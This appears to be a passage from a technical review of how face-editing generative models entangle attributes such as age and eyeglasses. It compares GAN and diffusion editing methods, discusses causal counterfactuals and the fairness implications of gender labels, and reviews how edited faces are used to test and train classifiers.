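The list a′ can specify "old" and "no glasses" together. If the flow has learned where the codes for each combination lie, the edit should produce an old face without glasses, although the flow has few examples of such faces to learn from. An added drawback, as Naveh and Hel-Or note, is that pre-trained networks must supply the attributes of every face before each edit.

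The Latent Transformer of Yao and colleagues is simpler. It trains a separate network for each attribute and edits codes in W+ by

T(w, α) = w + αf(w)

where f is a single linear layer. The direction f(w) varies from face to face, but each face still moves along a straight line. Training penalises three things: failing to change the target attribute, changing other attributes, and moving the code too far. A classifier that reads attributes directly from latent codes judges the first two, so training doesn't require generating any images.

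Yao and colleagues multiply the penalty for changing each non-target attribute by 1 − γ, where γ is the size of the correlation between that attribute and the target in the training data. This is meant to avoid forcing apart naturally related attributes such as "chubby" and "double chin". But if age and glasses correlated at 0.4, the penalty for adding glasses while ageing a face would drop to 60% of its full weight. The loss therefore gives the least protection to the attributes most correlated with the target. Even so, the method aged faces without adding glasses in their examples, and removing the penalty altogether made side effects worse.

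AdaTrans allows the path to bend. In 2023, Huang, Ma and colleagues, in *Adaptive Nonlinear Latent Transformation for Conditional Face Editing*, divided each edit into five steps:

w₍ₜ₎ = w₍ₜ₋₁₎ + s₍ₜ₎n₍ₜ₎

At each step t, a network computes a unit direction n and a step size s between 0 and 1 from the current code and the desired attributes. The edit can therefore start in a direction that ages the face, then change direction as the code approaches a region where people wear glasses, so as to avoid it.

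AdaTrans's training rewards edited images in which a classifier detects all the desired attributes, and penalises long moves through the latent space. It also rewards latent codes to which a separate density model assigns a high likelihood, to keep edits in the region where the generator works well. This last reward could easily encourage glasses, because most StyleGAN2 codes for old faces produce faces with glasses. The classifier reward apparently outweighs it, since the AdaTrans example had no glasses in a demanding test that turned children under 10 into people over 70.

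Huang and colleagues also trained versions with 1, 5 and 10 steps, and more steps gave better results. This suggests that bending the path helps, but the versions differed by only a few percentage points in how well they preserved other attributes. A network trained to finish in one step also learns shorter moves, so the shape of the path may not explain the whole difference.

These methods take more work than InterFaceGAN because they require training a new network for each generator and set of attributes. AdaTrans also learns directly from a classifier's predictions on the edited images, so a classifier that associates glasses with older age can distort the edits, as it can distort projection.

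### U-Face and MD-Face

Two methods from 2026 that are presented as unsupervised or label-free still depend indirectly on attribute labels, because both rely on boundary normals computed beforehand.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *U-Face*, put 10,000 latent codes into a matrix X and look for five directions, the columns of a matrix D:

minimise |X − DP|² − λ|D − S|²

P holds the coefficients that rebuild the codes from the five directions, S holds the boundary normals, and λ is a positive weight. The directions must be perpendicular and should have no negative entries, though the algorithm enforces the second constraint only approximately. If both held exactly, no two directions could use the same coordinate, because their dot product would be a sum of non-negative products, which is zero only if every product is zero.

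The first term resembles GANSpace, since it favours the directions that account for most of the variation in the codes. But it can't assign one of them to age, because rotating all five within the space they span would rebuild the codes equally well. The second term links each direction to an attribute by rewarding distance between the direction and that attribute's boundary normal. Two unit vectors are farthest apart when they point in opposite directions, so this term pulls each direction towards the InterFaceGAN direction with its sign reversed.

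Removing this term worsened the results more than removing either constraint did. The average correlation between changes in different attributes rose from 0.096 to 0.274, so the labels behind the boundary normals contribute a lot to U-Face's results.

In *MD-Face*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a network that outputs four directions for each latent code. The network is a mixture of experts, which combines the outputs of smaller networks using weights that depend on the input. Its main loss compares how directions change the image. Let J be the Jacobian of the generator, the matrix that converts a tiny change in the code into a change in the image. For a learned direction dᵢ and a boundary normal nⱼ, training pushes the cosine between Jdᵢ and Jnⱼ towards 1 if dᵢ and nⱼ belong to the same attribute, and towards 0 otherwise.

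The two aims can't both be met exactly if the image changes produced by two normals overlap. If the cosine between those changes is 0.5, the best compromise turns the learned change about 27 degrees away from the change produced by its own normal, compared with 30 degrees for full projection. MD-Face therefore works much like projection, but it measures the overlap in the image and recomputes it for each face.

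Cui and colleagues report the following attribute accuracies:

| Generator and method | Age | Gender | Smile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN, InterFaceGAN | 0.750 | 0.722 | 0.755 | 0.742 |
| PGGAN, MD-Face | 0.836 | 0.802 | 0.834 | 0.824 |
| StyleGAN, InterFaceGAN | 0.776 | 0.715 | 0.899 | 0.797 |
| StyleGAN, MD-Face | 0.714 | 0.835 | 0.884 | 0.811 |

MD-Face's improvement on PGGAN is substantial and covers all three attributes. On StyleGAN, the improvement comes entirely from gender, and MD-Face is less accurate than InterFaceGAN on age. Without the loss that uses boundary normals, its average on StyleGAN falls to 0.695, below every competing method Cui and colleagues tested.

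MD-Face's accuracy table leaves out eyeglasses, even though the paper's opening example of entanglement is a face that loses its glasses as it gets younger. U-Face's five attributes don't include eyeglasses either, so neither method's measurements show whether it separates age from glasses better than older methods do.

### Which comparisons are fair

The fairest comparisons, like Attribute Dependency, measure side effects at equal amounts of change in the target attribute. Yao et al. and Huang et al. both do this by editing faces at a range of strengths and plotting how often the other attributes stay the same against how often the target changes.

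Yao and colleagues compared the Latent Transformer, GANSpace and InterFaceGAN on 1,000 FFHQ photographs at ten editing strengths, using an attribute classifier that none of the methods had trained with. All three performed well for beard, gender and smile. For other attributes, the Latent Transformer preserved more for the same change in the target attribute.

Huang and colleagues tested edits to age (young or not), gender and eyeglasses. They gave every method latent codes from the same encoder and increased the edit strength until 99% of the edits succeeded. AdaTrans preserved the other attributes better than InterFaceGAN, StyleFlow and the Latent Transformer, whether one attribute changed or two, and it still did better with only 128 labelled examples per attribute. This is the best evidence that a more flexible path separates the three attributes better, although it comes from AdaTrans's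 developers. The test also counts an attribute as preserved unless its label flips, so it misses smaller side effects.

Naveh and Hel-Or compare a different set of methods, again with glasses included. Their own method, MDSE, gives each attribute several directions, so that age can involve hair colour in one edit and wrinkles in another. They changed five attributes at once in 1,000 generated faces, towards independently chosen targets, and calculated the correlations between the resulting changes in attribute scores:

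| Method | Age and glasses | Age and gender |
|---|---|---|
| SeFa | 0.367 | 0.533 |
| InterFaceGAN | 0.600 | 0.565 |
| StyleFlow | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| MDSE | 0.363 | 0.388 |

Suppose that age and glasses edits are equally strong and affect each other's attribute equally. A correlation of 0.600 then means that each edit changes the other attribute a third as much as its own, and 0.367 means about a fifth as much. By this measure, SeFa separates age from glasses much better than InterFaceGAN does and almost as well as MDSE.

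The measure has a serious weakness because it does not check whether edits changed the attributes they targeted. A method that changed age and glasses at random would score close to zero, which counts as a good result. SeFa's directions were never fitted to attributes, so part of its good score may come from edits that missed their targets.

Liu and colleagues use the same kind of correlation for U-Face and report 0.311 for age and gender, compared with 0.388 for MDSE. That comparison is doubtful. Their figures for InterFaceGAN, SeFa and MDSE match Naveh and Hel-Or's to three decimal places on all six attribute pairs that both studies cover, 18 figures in total. They say they ran every method themselves and averaged three runs, but a new experiment would be very unlikely to reproduce every figure exactly. They probably reused the older numbers, in which case U-Face was tested on different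 images and with a different procedure from the other methods.

MD-Face's comparison with InterFaceGAN is also hard to interpret because it reports a single accuracy for each edit, which does not show the trade-off between changing the target attribute and preserving everything else.

None of these comparisons includes SC2GAN or class means fitted to balanced codes. AdaTrans has beaten an ordinary InterFaceGAN direction, but a better fixed direction might close much of the gap without training a new editing network.

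## What an edit of age or gender should leave unchanged

Whether glasses that appear during ageing are an error depends on the purpose of the edit, though comparisons of editing methods usually count them as one. They are an error if the edit is meant to show how a particular person would look if only their age changed. But someone who wants a typical older version of a face should accept glasses on some of the results, because older people wear them more often.

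The question of what this person would look like at another age is about an intervention, which sets one attribute and lets others change only if that attribute affects them. It differs from the conditional question of what older people typically look like, which is about everyone who shares an attribute.

*CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) trained face generators on CelebA that can sample faces either by conditioning on an attribute or by intervening to set it. It assumes that gender affects whether someone has a moustache, but not the reverse. Conditioning on a moustache gave only men, because almost everyone with a moustache in CelebA is labelled male. Intervening to set the moustache gave both men and women with moustaches, although the training data had almost no such women. Under the paper's assumptions, 42% of these faces should be male, the same share as in the whole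 dataset.

An InterFaceGAN age edit intervenes on the latent code, but its direction comes from comparing faces that score as old with faces that score as young. The procedure doesn't separate the effects of ageing on a face from traits that merely accompany age in photographs.

### What a table of age and glasses leaves open

Suppose a dataset contains 100 people:

| | Glasses | No glasses | Total |
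|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Old | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The conditional question has a definite answer here: 60% of old people wear glasses, against 20% of young people. Now take the 40 young people without glasses and ask how many would wear them if they were old. Very different histories fit the same table:

- The photographer found the old people in a library and the young ones at a swimming pool, and age has no effect on glasses. None of the 40 would gain them.
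- Ageing gives glasses to 20 of the 40, and the 10 who already wear them carry on. Half would gain them.
- Ageing gives glasses to 30 of the 40, while the 10 young wearers all give theirs up, perhaps after eye surgery. Three-quarters would gain them.

A million more photographs would make the percentages in the table more precise without ruling out any of these histories. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) proved a more general result, that images and their labels almost never determine how an image would change under an intervention. In their example, 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair. They built two models that match these data exactly. If a young man without grey hair were old, he would have it with probability 0.4 in one model and probability 0 in the other.

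A causal graph, a diagram of which attributes affect which, narrows the range. If age affects hair colour and no hidden factor influences both, the probability in their example must lie between 25% and 50%. For the glasses table, the same formulas give a range of 50% to 75%, which excludes the library and the swimming pool.

Unlabelled features are even harder to handle. If half of people smile at every age, a model in which ageing always reverses a person's expression fits the data as well as one in which ageing never changes it. Pan and Bareinboim therefore ask the user for a causal graph and a "care set" of features that matter, and require only those features to stay within the calculated limits. This means someone has to decide what an age edit may change before anyone can measure whether the edit is right.

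### Which features go with age, and which with gender

Hair loses its pigment with age, so an edit that ages a face should often turn the hair grey, whatever the purpose of the edit. The editor should therefore not project hair colour out of the age direction. Dyeing someone's hair grey does not make them older, however, so an editor changing hair colour should project age out of the hair direction.

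In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues likewise call it appropriate that their age direction changed hair colour and baldness. They warn that this doesn't show the generator had learned that ageing turns hair grey, since the latent space contains "no model of causation". An age direction would turn hair grey just as readily if older celebrities in the training photographs had grey hair only because it was fashionable.

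Beards can be treated like grey hair. A gender edit may add or remove a beard, because biology affects who can grow one, but a beard edit should not change gender. Since men also shave, an edit that turns a woman into a man does not have to add a beard.

Some recent benchmarks build such judgements into their scoring. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) makes older faces balder by design, while its baldness edit works on both men and women. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) tests editing methods on 19,962 CelebA photographs with a causal graph over four attributes: young, male, no beard and bald. The graph omits eyeglasses, so it can't be used to judge an age edit that adds them. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) uses a vision-language model to draw a new graph for every image. This saves work, but edits then score well for matching the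 model's graph, even where the graph is wrong.

Make-up is harder because its link with gender is a matter of convention. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion-based editor to change the apparent sex of people in photographs. With advice from fairness experts, they chose nine visible characteristics that the edit was allowed to change, including facial hair, jawline and Adam's apple. They then added make-up as a tenth, partly because of the editor's limitations, while acknowledging that it is not a sex characteristic. Most of the feminine-looking people in the photographs wore make-up, and the editor tended to remove it when making them look male. Keeping to the original nine would have meant discarding image pairs just because the make-up had changed.

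Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a deeper objection. A causal graph treats sex as a trait that exists on its own and causes other things, each of which can change separately. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. If wearing make-up is partly what it means to be seen as a woman in some society, there may be no fact about how "changing only sex" would affect make-up use. This is a strong argument against a single correct gender edit, but a much weaker one against edits of visible features, because an editor can add lipstick or shorten hair and say exactly what changed.

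Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also use graduate admissions at Berkeley to distinguish total effects from direct effects. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to competitive ones. The total effect of sex includes its influence through the choice of department, while the direct effect holds the department fixed. Similarly, a gender edit that lets make-up change measures a total effect on a classifier, and one that keeps make-up fixed measures a direct effect. Either can be useful if the researcher says which it is.

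Reading glasses are partly a consequence of age, so a forecast of how someone will look at their desk in thirty years could reasonably include them. But wearing them doesn't change a person's age, so an edit intended to change age alone should neither add nor remove them.

### What the labels "male" and "young" record

CelebA's labellers saw only photographs, so the label "male" can at most record how someone looked to them. Ramaswamy and colleagues assume it refers to perceived gender expression. They also found that the label "young" depends on gender, since the men labelled young look much older than the women labelled young and, in some examples, older than women labelled not young.

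A classifier that learned this double standard would distort projection, just as one that associates glasses with age does. Making a face more masculine while holding its "young" score fixed would then also make the person look older.

Other labels are wrong. When Wu and colleagues had two people agree on corrected labels for samples of CelebA, they found errors in 43% of the photographs labelled bald and 39% of those labelled as having a beard, though some of these were borderline cases, such as stubble. The error rates for "male" and "eyeglasses" were only 4% and 3%. A benchmark that uses classifiers trained on CelebA is therefore much less reliable for scoring edits of beards and baldness than for scoring edits of glasses.

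Denton and colleagues refused to edit the "male" attribute. They objected that the label treats gender as binary and visible to an observer, which harms people who do not fit those assumptions. They also noted that celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression, so the edit would only change features that people conventionally read as signs of gender. They recommend editing observable characteristics instead.

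Some of the harm can be measured. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites tests in which commercial face-analysis services performed consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary genders. It also argues that gender is a matter of self-identification, which a photograph cannot determine. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that asking what would happen if someone's race or another social category were different may require an incoherent theory of what that category is.

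Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) reply in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* that a generated face belongs to nobody, so it has no gender identity to get wrong. It does have a perceived gender, just as people see Michelangelo's *David*, a marble statue, as male. They recorded perceived gender on a five-step scale from female to male instead of as a yes/no label. They kept to a single scale because their annotators could not reliably report anything more detailed. Companies already sell software that makes such judgements, and measuring its errors requires some version of the category. This is a good defence of testing with generated faces, but it does not extend to labelling real people.

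### Testing classifiers with edited faces

The choice between the two questions matters most when researchers use edited faces to test other software. Suppose a smile detector is less accurate for people with beards. Bearded people in ordinary photographs also differ from others in age, gender and expression, so the beards may not be the cause. Researchers can check by adding a beard to the same face, but only if the edit changes nothing else.

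Denton and colleagues tested a smile classifier that was 89% accurate on CelebA. They trained a progressive GAN with 128-number codes and fitted each attribute's direction to 800 codes with the attribute and 800 without it. They measured each edit's effect by re-scoring the edited faces with the classifier.

Edits to age, blond hair, stubble and heavy make-up sometimes changed the smile classifier's output even though the mouth looked the same. If the make-up direction had also widened the smile, the change in output would have been correct. To keep the edits from altering the smile, Denton and colleagues balanced smiling between the images with and without each attribute before fitting its direction, and balanced the "male" label too. But they fitted the directions with a linear classifier, and Doubinsky and colleagues' results suggest that doing so can undo some of the balancing.

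When Denton and colleagues looked at the images themselves, the expressions seemed stable, but the make-up edit often changed hairstyle or hair colour and sometimes added or removed a beard. The smile classifier's apparent response to make-up may therefore have been a response to hair. They proposed having people rate how much each non-target attribute changed, but left that to future work.

Balakrishnan and colleagues put human ratings at the centre of their test, which examined classifiers that label faces male or female:

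1. Paid annotators rated 5,000 random StyleGAN2 faces for attributes such as gender, age, skin colour and hair length. An attribute classifier would have been cheaper, but its biases could have leaked into the directions.
2. The researchers fitted a direction for each attribute in StyleGAN2's intermediate latent space and made it perpendicular to the normals of all the others. Before this step, shortening the hair also made faces more masculine.
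3. They moved a random code to a point that was neutral for skin colour, hair length and gender, then generated the eight combinations of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female. They did this 1,000 times.
4. Annotators rated all 8,000 new faces. The researchers removed those that looked fake or ambiguous, then removed children and teenagers, which left 5,335.
5. They compared the classifiers' answers with the annotators' ratings and ignored what each edit had been meant to produce.

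This took about 520,000 ratings and ten hours. At 1.2 cents per rating, the cost was roughly $6,200.

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, an earlier test set, consists of portraits of politicians from Scandinavia and Africa. Commercial classifiers made by far the most errors on the portraits of dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained one classifier on CelebA and another on FairFace, a more balanced dataset, and found the same pattern on their replica of the benchmark.

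On the generated grids, both classifiers still made more errors on women, especially women with short hair, but skin colour had no consistent effect. A regression on all the rated attributes linked errors to facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age, with a negligible role for skin colour. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference from the parliamentary photographs to hair. Those photographs include almost no light-skinned women with short hair, so a classifier that misjudges short-haired women will appear to misjudge dark-skinned women. An engineer relying on the photographs might add more dark-skinned women to the training set, while one relying on the grids might add short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour.

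Both results can be correct because they measure different things. The photographs show how often dark-skinned women in that population get the wrong label, which is what matters to those women. The grids are used to estimate what skin colour contributes when the other rated attributes stay the same.

Side effects of the edits weaken the finding about skin colour, however. Editing dark-skinned men's faces to look female tended to add earrings, which a classifier could use to recognise the faces as female. This would hide a real difficulty with dark-skinned women, and the regression cannot adjust for earrings because the annotators did not rate them. Lengthening men's hair also sometimes added a beard, which may explain why long hair did not increase errors on men. The annotators did rate beards, so the regression can adjust for them.

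Adjusting for beards and make-up also changes how to interpret the gender result. If those features are partly effects of gender, the regression excludes the part of gender's effect that acts through them, so its estimate is closer to a direct effect.

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) extended the approach to software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Side effects are especially harmful here, because an age edit that alters bone structure may make the face look like a different person's. The study therefore had nine annotators judge each of 48,000 pairs of faces and used their consensus as the correct answer. The annotators found matching about equally easy in all the demographic groups, which suggests that the edits had not damaged identity more in some groups than in others. Three recognition models were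 nonetheless less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones.

Automatic checks can catch some side effects with less effort. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) compared 480 pairs of edited photographs and found an average difference of 0.141 inside the face region and 0.022 outside it. This suggests that clothes and backgrounds changed little, but the check would miss new glasses or make-up because they lie inside the face region.

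### Using edited faces as training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues used latent edits to correct a classifier instead of testing it. If most people with hats in the training photographs also wear glasses, a hat classifier may come to rely on the glasses. For each generated face, they made a partner with the same predicted score for the target attribute (the hat) and the opposite score for the attribute to ignore (the glasses):

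target score(z′) = target score(z)

other score(z′) = −other score(z)

They reached z′ by moving the code along the projected direction until the second score changed sign. They then added 160,000 such pairs to CelebA's 162,770 training photographs.

With gender as the attribute to ignore, the experiment covered 14 target attributes whose labels did not seem to depend on gender. The classifier missed a different share of positive cases for men than for women, and adding edited generated faces to its training data reduced this gap from an average of 16.7 percentage points to 13.9. Average precision, a measure of accuracy, fell from 83.9 to 83.0. Each gap is uncertain by about 5 points, so this is modest evidence of an improvement. Adding only unedited generated faces made the fairness measures worse than adding none, which suggests that the edits helped.

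Training can tolerate side effects that would invalidate a test. If removing a person's glasses also changes their nose, the image is still useful for training a hat classifier. A change to the target attribute, here the hat, is more serious because the edited and unedited images both receive the label predicted for the unedited one. If removing the glasses also removes the hat, the training set will contain a bareheaded person labelled "hat".

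Ramaswamy and colleagues tried discarding pairs whose predicted target label had changed. Average precision fell slightly, from 82.6 to 82.1, so wrong labels were probably not a major problem overall. But the same classifier both assigned and checked the labels.

Ramaswamy and colleagues' results for arched eyebrows show how hard it can be to tell a biased classifier from a faulty edit. Only 2.3% of the training photographs show masculine-looking people labelled as having arched eyebrows. When they edited faces to produce this combination, the original classifier's eyebrow score changed by 0.41, although the eyebrows were supposed to stay the same. For feminine-looking faces without arched eyebrows, which make up 33.7% of the photographs, it changed by only 0.094. They acknowledge that the classifier may judge the rare faces badly or that the edit may have flattened their eyebrows. Human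 ratings of the edited faces could have distinguished between these explanations.

Jung and colleagues asked human annotators to rate edited image pairs. The annotators accepted only 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA and 144 of 632 from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The researchers then used the accepted CelebA pairs to test classifiers for blond hair. When they trained a classifier on unfiltered edits and penalized it for giving the two images of a pair different answers, the share of predictions that changed with apparent sex fell from 10.3% to 2.5%. On ordinary photographs, however, the accuracy gap between men and women grew from 47 to 51 percentage points.

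Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which correlate with sex without being caused by it. An edit that correctly leaves hair length unchanged does not train the classifier to stop relying on it. They reduced both problems by also training the classifier to imitate an ordinary classifier, which they had found to depend less on such features.

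## Entangled directions in diffusion and text-to-image models

Most new image generators are diffusion models, not GANs, and ageing a face in them can also add glasses. In *AttDiff-GAN*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) aged photographs from CelebA-HQ with seven existing editors, and three of the editors also added glasses. Two, HFGI and StyleRes, move codes along directions in a GAN's latent space. The third, DiffAE, does the same in a diffusion autoencoder, which involves no adversarial training.

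This evidence consists of example images, but it makes GAN training an unlikely cause, because the other four editors are GANs too. Unlike the three that failed, they don't use fixed attribute directions. Huang, Luo and colleagues blame the directions, which are often not at right angles to one another. Removing them may not be enough to solve the problem. Their own editor uses a trained network instead, and a version that chose the style of the edit without using the input face also got the glasses wrong when ageing.

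### Where a diffusion model has directions

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. In training, a network receives a photograph x₀ mixed with Gaussian noise,

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · noise

and learns to predict the noise. The number αₜ shrinks as the step number t rises, so late steps are almost pure noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps. A text-to-image model also gives the network a text embedding, the numbers that a text encoder computes from a prompt. There are at least three places to add an attribute direction:

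- **The semantic code.** A diffusion autoencoder has an encoder that summarises a photograph in one code, which then guides every step. The starting noise holds fine details such as skin texture.
- **Internal features.** Halfway through the denoising network, the image shrinks to an 8×8 grid with 512 channels. These features, taken over all steps, are called h-space.
- **The text embedding.** Here the edit changes the numbers that represent the prompt.

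The starting noise is a fourth place to look for attribute directions, but a poor one. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) needed more than 200 labelled examples to find a smile direction in the noise, compared with only a few in h-space.

### Age and glasses in h-space

Haas and colleagues followed InterFaceGAN's procedure closely with a diffusion model trained on CelebA, but computed class-mean directions in h-space instead of fitting an SVM. They then used projection to separate the directions for smiling, glasses, age, gender and hats. To test the result, they edited 100 faces at a time, ten times over, and scored the edits with CLIP:

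| Edit | Projected? | Change in glasses score | Change in age score | Change in gender score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | No | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Glasses | Yes | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Age | No | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Age | Yes | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Gender | No | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Gender | Yes | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Before projection, the glasses edit changed the age score twice as much as the glasses score. The gender score changed by 0.66 in all three unprojected edits and in the hat edit. This looks like a ceiling effect, probably because the edits pushed nearly every face to the same end of CLIP's gender scale.

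Haas and colleagues conclude that a simple linear projection can disentangle the directions. That fairly describes the gender edit but not the age edit. Projection barely changed the age edit's effect on glasses (0.40 to 0.38), and the effect per point of age rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Projection also raised the glasses edit's effect on hats from 0.14 to 0.36.

So ageing a face adds glasses here even along a direction perpendicular to the fitted glasses direction, as it does in StyleGAN's W space. The reason may again be that the features in h-space vary more in some directions than in others, or that the link between age and glasses differs from face to face. CLIP may also rate old faces as more likely to have glasses, even when none are visible.

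### Facial movements in a diffusion autoencoder

Haas and colleagues fitted their directions to faces the model generated. Kirchner and colleagues used a generator trained on FFHQ but fitted their directions to photographs from a separate collection, DISFA, which has about 45,000 images of only 32 people, with ratings for 12 facial muscle movements. Movements that occur together in DISFA can therefore end up in the same direction even if the generator can separate them.

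Their main defence was to predict each movement from the code z and from the labels of related movements. With one related movement, the model is

movement₁ = w·z + c · movement₂ + constant

and only w becomes the editing direction. Whatever the second label already explains, w doesn't have to.

This turns out to be close to projection. Suppose the two movements are exact linear functions of the code, a·z and b·z. Ridge regression, one of the methods they used, prefers small weights. If its penalty is slight and covers c as well, the solution is

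w = a − cb, with c = (a·b) / (1 + |b|²)

Full projection would subtract more, (a·b)/|b|² copies of b, so in this simplified case adding the labels removes only part of the overlap. This is consistent with the mild link between cheek-raising and smiling that Kirchner and colleagues still found.

Kirchner and colleagues advise against including labels for the consequences of a movement, such as "surprised". Raised eyebrows and an open mouth can both make a face look surprised. Among equally surprised faces, those with lower eyebrows will tend to have their mouths open wider, so holding "surprised" fixed would link two movements that may be unrelated. Kirchner and colleagues used projection for glasses because DISFA has no labels for them.

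They then made about 320,000 faces, each with one movement switched on. The average absolute correlation between movements was 0.09, down from 0.16 in the real photographs. Clean edits should produce about the same figure, because if exactly one of 12 movements is active in every image, any two of them have a correlation of −1/11, or about −0.09. Much of the drop, though, comes from switching on one movement at a time.

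A better test is whether training on these generated faces stops a movement detector from confusing movements that usually occur together. On real photographs of people it had not seen, a detector trained only on real images wrongly reported an absent movement about 14% of the time when another was present. Adding the generated faces to its training data cut this to about 6.5%. Edits that still moved the usual muscles together would probably not have that effect.

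### Directions made from prompts

Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, compute directions without any images. A language model writes pairs of contrasting prompts, and the text encoder turns them into embeddings. The edit adds the direction from one set's mean embedding to the other's to the embedding of the user's prompt. The encoder produces a separate vector for each token (roughly a word), and the method changes only the vectors of relevant tokens, such as "man" in a prompt about a man. Changing all the vectors made the edits somewhat stronger but altered much more of the picture. The visible difference from the original image, measured by a network called DreamSim, rose from 0.20 to 0.34.

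They also tried a deliberately bad set of prompts for age, in which the old people were mostly men. A typical pair contrasted "a young woman" with "a old man", and moving along the resulting direction changed gender as well as age. The edit affected gender less when they used balanced prompts, such as "young person" and "old person", and averaged only the embeddings of the words for age.

The generator and the encoder stayed the same, so the method of building the direction must have caused the difference. But two parts of that method changed at once, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of balanced prompts from that of choosing the right words. The result is also shown only in example images.

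Prompt pairs can be much more skewed than photographs or much cleaner, depending on their wording. If A is the shift in an embedding from young to old and M is the shift from woman to man, then pairs that all go from a young woman to an old man give the direction A + M, which includes the full gender difference. If both prompts in every pair say "person", or both say "woman", the direction is just A, assuming the shifts add. White did something similar for his blur vector by blurring a copy of every photograph, but nobody can photograph the same person at two ages on the same day. Balancing a sample of photographs equalises only the labelled attributes, whereas changing one word of a prompt leaves its description of the clothes, room and lighting unchanged.

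Two prompts that differ only in age may still produce images that differ in gender or eyeglasses. The encoder may place "old person" closer to "man" than "young person" is, and the generator may draw glasses on old people whatever the direction. Ekin and Gandelsman also found that steering cannot produce what the generator cannot draw. Their base model drew five fingers even when prompted for a six-fingered hand, so steering could not add the sixth.

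### Angles between text directions

In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön (2026) examined the geometry of text directions in the embeddings of CLIP's text encoder. For each of ten professions, they embedded a plain prompt and the same prompt with a word such as "female" or "black" added, and subtracted the first embedding from the second. They then averaged the differences and tested the resulting vectors in the text-to-image models FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

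The vectors were not orthogonal. Even "male" and "female" had a positive cosine similarity, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. Sambandham and Schön call this entanglement and suggest that the two vectors share a component for something like "human subject".

A shared component can produce this result without any side effect. Suppose either word shifts the embedding by s, and "male" adds g while "female" subtracts it, with s and g at right angles. Then

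(s + g)·(s − g) = |s|² − |g|²

which is positive whenever s is longer than g. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels s and leaves a pure gender direction. The positive cosine comes from measuring both words against a prompt that mentions neither.

Adding the vectors worked fairly well. The sum of "black" and "female", for example, closely matched the vector for "black female", and every sum had a cosine above 0.87 with the vector for the combined group. A component shared by all the vectors would also raise these cosines, so the generated images are better evidence. For most groups, the share of images showing the intended race and gender differed by less than 3% between the summed vector and the combined group's own vector, with 100 images per condition.

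Their tests on four new professions also allow a rough check for side effects, using a diversity score that runs from 0 (everyone in one group) to 1 (equal groups). In FLUX, the gender vectors raised the gender diversity of mechanics from 0.08 to 1.00. Across all four professions and both models, these vectors raised or lowered racial diversity by at most 0.14. Vectors for race and gender together raised racial diversity to between 0.79 and 0.98. Directions that were far from orthogonal thus had only small side effects on this measure, though the score would not change if one majority group replaced another. Sambandham and Schön did not test age or glasses.

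They describe the space as locally linear, but they showed only that the gender score kept changing in one direction as they moved "carpenter" towards female and "nurse" towards male, not that it changed at a constant rate. The majority gender flipped at a strength of about 0.75 for carpenters and 1.5 for nurses, and above 3 the people stopped looking like carpenters or nurses.

### What the training images contribute

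For diffusion models, there is an experiment that varies how attributes go together in the training data, although it uses coloured digits. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, trained one model on every combination of digit and colour equally often, another on unequal shares, and a third with some combinations missing. They then requested combinations in two ways. One gives the model the digit and colour together. The other adds its separate predictions for the digit and the colour and subtracts its prediction with no request, which is correct only if the model treats the two as independent. The table shows how often the image had the right digit and colour:

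| Training images | Requested together | Combined from separate predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations, equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| All combinations, unequal shares | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Some combinations missing | 33.14% | 7.40% |

The middle row is the one that resembles age and glasses. The model could generate every requested combination, but its separate representations of digit and colour had picked up the correlation. Gaudi and colleagues set the shares themselves, so this is good evidence that skewed training data is enough to cause the problem. Something similar happens with faces. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) reports that a model trained on CelebA produced beards on "blond females" when that combination was missing from its training data.

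Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, correct a trained model by fine-tuning it with a weight on each example:

weight = P(label) / P(label | other attributes)

In the imaginary population of 100 people used earlier, with glasses as the label, each young person in glasses would count double and each old person in glasses would count two-thirds. The method needs examples of every combination of attributes, and its developers did not test it on faces.

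A diffusion model trained on balanced data may still produce unbalanced images. *Gaussian Harmony* (2023) reports that a model trained on equal numbers of men and women produced more men than women. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) found that diffusion models strayed further than GANs from the proportions in a balanced training set. Both results concern how often each attribute appears, not whether attributes appear together.

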